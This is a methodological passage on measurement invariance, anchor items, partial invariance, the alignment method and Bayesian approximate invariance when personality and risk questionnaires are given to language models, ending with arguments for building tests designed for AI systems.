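Methods for choosing anchors also make assumptions. A common method tests each item against all the others, which works only if the DIF cancels out. In the example, this would attribute 0.30 points to attitude and wrongly give all eight sound items a DIF of −0.15. Other methods assume that most items are sound. Strobl and colleagues point out that researchers can't verify either assumption with real data. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* adds that even one faulty anchor can make the results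 misleading, and that stepwise methods for removing faulty anchors still assume a reasonably large set of good ones.

Partial invariance keeps most loadings and intercepts equal between groups but lets those of a few items differ. The original paper is Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén's *Testing for the equivalence of factor covariance and mean structures* (1989). Researchers commonly find those items with the modification index, which estimates how much the model's fit would improve if one parameter could differ between the groups. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, cites the 1989 paper for this method.

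van de Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues (2013), in *Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis*, report a proposed minimum of two items with equal loadings and intercepts, but say that researchers have debated the procedure a great deal. Their own data show why. They asked 570 psychologists and 504 psychiatrists in the Netherlands how willing they were to implement a new payment policy. On a four-item scale from 1 to 5, the psychologists averaged 2.46 and the psychiatrists 2.23. Metric invariance held, but requiring equal intercepts significantly worsened the fit.

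The four intercepts differed by 0.193, 0.235, 0.167 and 0.324. These differences average 0.23, which is the whole gap between the groups, because a model with free intercepts treats the groups as equally willing, and any real difference in willingness appears in the intercepts. If only the last intercept were freed, the other three items would have an average gap of about 0.20, which the model would treat as a difference in willingness. The four gaps alone can't show whether that is correct.

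### The alignment method

Asparouhov and Muthén (2014), in *Multiple-Group Factor Analysis Alignment*, introduced a method that doesn't require researchers to pick anchors. It first fits a separate version of the factor model in each group, with an average attitude of 0 and a variance of 1. It then searches for the group averages and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible. For two groups of equal size, it minimises

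F = Σ f(λ_i1 − λ_i2) + Σ f(α_i1 − α_i2)

where λ_i1 and α_i1 are the loading and intercept of item i in group 1, and f(x) is approximately √|x|. The square root makes one large difference cheaper than several small ones. A single difference of 4 costs 2, but four differences of 1 cost 4 in total. As Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, explain, the method therefore prefers solutions in which a few items differ a lot and the rest hardly differ.

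In the ten-item example, F is 5.0 if attitude accounts for 0 points, 1.7 if it accounts for 0.15, 4.6 for 0.30 and 6.7 for 0.75. Alignment would choose 0.15, which gives the lowest F and matches the obvious interpretation. But it does so by assuming that a few large faults are more likely than many small ones. If eight items had the same fault and only two were sound, the method would treat the eight as sound, as Asparouhov and Muthén warn. Strobl and colleagues proved that in the simplest item response model with two groups, the best alignment always makes at least one item match exactly, so the method may in effect choose a single anchor.

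Response bias is a particular problem for the alignment method. Suppose two models have the same attitude, but one answers 0.4 points higher on every item of a scale with five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items. After reverse-scoring, its intercepts are 0.4 higher on the forward-keyed items and 0.4 lower on the reverse-keyed items. A plain average correctly shows no difference. Alignment minimizes F, which is 6.3 for the correct answer but 4.5 when five items match exactly, so it would report a difference of 0.4 in one direction or the other. Researchers should therefore estimate and remove response bias before they use alignment.

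Muthén and Asparouhov suggest that alignment is trustworthy if no more than about 25% of the loadings and intercepts differ between groups. They tested it on a 17-question civics exam that over 40,000 students took in 14 countries, in 1999 or 2009. About 22% of the parameters differed, and simulations based on the results recovered the group averages well. Alignment failed for two of the four factors when Yang and Ma analyzed the survey of trust in scientists. They had also tried partial invariance, but the program found no solution.

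### Approximate invariance and effect sizes

Approximate Bayesian invariance lets every intercept differ slightly between groups. Researchers specify in advance how large they expect the differences to be, and the analysis combines this expectation, called a prior, with the data. For example, a prior with mean 0 and variance 0.05 means that researchers expect 95% of the differences to lie between −0.44 and 0.44.

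According to van de Schoot and colleagues, this approach suits scales with many small differences, while partial invariance suits scales with one or two large ones. This approach assumes the small differences roughly cancel out. If all ten intercepts were 0.15 higher in model B, most of that shift would still show up as a difference in attitude.

The approximate test is also more lenient than the exact test. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* applied both to European survey data from 90 combinations of country and year. Average scores were comparable across 73 of these by the approximate test but only 37 by the exact test. These counts don't show which test is right about the 36 that passed only the approximate one.

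Effect sizes show how much a failure of invariance matters. Dividing an item's DIF in points by the standard deviation of the answers shows how faulty the item is. With a standard deviation of 1.2, for instance, 0.9 points is 0.75 standard deviations. The total effect on the score is more useful for comparing averages, and it accounts for 0.15 of the 0.30 points in the example. Some indices square the differences before averaging them, so they can't show whether DIF in opposite directions cancels out. All these effect sizes depend on the choice of anchor, because the DIF values do.

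### What is feasible with a few dozen models

In *Investigating the Applicability of Alignment*, Wen and Hu (2022) used simulations to find how many respondents alignment needs. When all the items were sound, it needed 150 to 250 per group, depending on the number of groups. When some items were faulty, it needed 250 per group with many groups and 350 per group with few.

Samples of language models are far too small for this. Even the largest personality study, with 244 models, would have only 122 per group if split in half, and the simulations assume independent respondents. Treating each of Meyer and colleagues' 56 models as a group doesn't help, because the respondents would then be repeated runs of one model. It would also create 1,540 pairs of groups to compare on every item.

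| Method | With a few dozen related models |
|---|---|
| Balanced keying and swapped options | Feasible, even with two models |
| Rewriting suspicious items | Feasible, even with two models |
| Anchor items | Feasible if there is outside evidence that the anchors are sound |
| Partial invariance in a factor model | Rarely feasible, because the factor model needs more respondents |
| Alignment | Not feasible with models as respondents |
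| Approximate Bayesian invariance | A program may give an answer, but the prior will largely determine it |

To illustrate the last problem, suppose an item's true DIF is 0.9, the prior variance is 0.05, and a small sample gives the estimate a standard error of 0.2. If we hold the difference in attitude fixed, the analysis shrinks the estimated DIF to 0.9 × 0.05/(0.05 + 0.2²) = 0.5. With a standard error of 0.05, it would shrink only to 0.86.

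Alignment becomes feasible if each model plays several hundred personas, but the result wouldn't apply to the models' default characters.

### What to report when no adjustment is defensible

If the bank has no good reason to trust any particular anchor, it can report the gap on each of the ten items separately. "B is more willing to bet a day's income" is a useful finding for a bank that worries about gambling-like trades, and it doesn't require the other nine items to measure the same thing. The bank still has to rule out a response bias on that item.

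It can also report how one model changes. A new system prompt might lower A's scores on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, after reverse-scoring. Any intercepts that stay the same under both prompts cancel out when the bank subtracts A's old scores from its new ones. The bank can then tell whether the prompt made A more cautious, but not whether A is now more cautious than B.

A third option is to give a range of scores across different sets of items. In the example, B leads by 0.15 points if the bank leaves out items 9 and 10, and by 0.34 points if it leaves out any two of the others. B is ahead on every set of eight items, so the ranking doesn't depend on a couple of unusual ones, but its lead can more than double depending on which two are left out. Such a range can miss a response bias, so the bank should also compare the scores from forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. If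 the two sets rank the models differently, the bank shouldn't claim a ranking.

Yang and Ma reported their results under three ways of scoring, which showed that one conclusion depended on the scoring. In the original study, people with populist attitudes to science trusted scientists less, but this association wasn't significant with the aligned scores. The main reason was that the aligned scores left out two factors, since unaligned scores on the remaining two gave similar results.

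### Tests built for AI systems

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop adapting human tests and build new ones for AI. Psychologists choose and score the items of a human test using data from a particular human population, so the loadings may not hold for language models. The construct may not apply to models either, because it summarises regularities in human lives. Anxiety, for example, might be meaningless for a model, and models might differ in important ways that have no human equivalent.

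They also argue that human-like scores are weak evidence of human-like traits. On one personality test with a scale from 1 to 5, people's average scores range from 2.89 to 3.66 depending on the trait, so a model that always answers 3 will look roughly human. A good test should be able to show that a model lacks the trait.

Under one definition of validity, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Researchers could train copies of one model to accept different amounts of risk and check whether their scores differ accordingly. An item written for AI agents might present a choice between a quick database update with a 2% chance of deleting records and a slower one with no such risk. This is closer to the work a model does than a question about skydiving.

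The argument is strongest against questionnaires like DOSPERT, which ask about a human life, and weaker against lotteries, which only require the respondent to choose between payoffs. A new test would also have to be invariant across models and personas, and Sühr and colleagues don't assume it would be. For example, a model with extensive training in programming may know that the database has a backup, and so accept the quick update without being any bolder. A model playing a novelist may have no basis for an answer.

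Contreras's questionnaire shows that AI-specific content isn't enough to make self-reports match behavior. He had the 25 models answer 20 ordinary user prompts five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies. Across the five factors, the models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. For guardedness, which includes refusing ambiguous requests, the correlation was −0.14, even though people rated this trait most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded.

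His results also depended on the question format. Statements and short scenarios meant to measure the same tendency produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07. This is a failure of convergent validity, not invariance, but it means that the choice of format could change the ranking. The study didn't measure risk attitude, and the problem may come from its questionnaire format, since the models still had to describe themselves. A test based on decisions might do better.

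Contreras also had language models rate the replies. For responsiveness, the factor closest to being a good assistant, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it is a reason to check a new risk test against human judgements or actual outcomes as well as other models' ratings.

A test calibrated on this year's models may also not work the same way on next year's. The civics exam dealt with a similar problem by repeating 17 questions ten years apart. Developers of a risk test could likewise keep some items unchanged and give them to old and new models together. They would have to keep those items private, because a model that had seen them in training might reproduce a published answer instead of making a choice.
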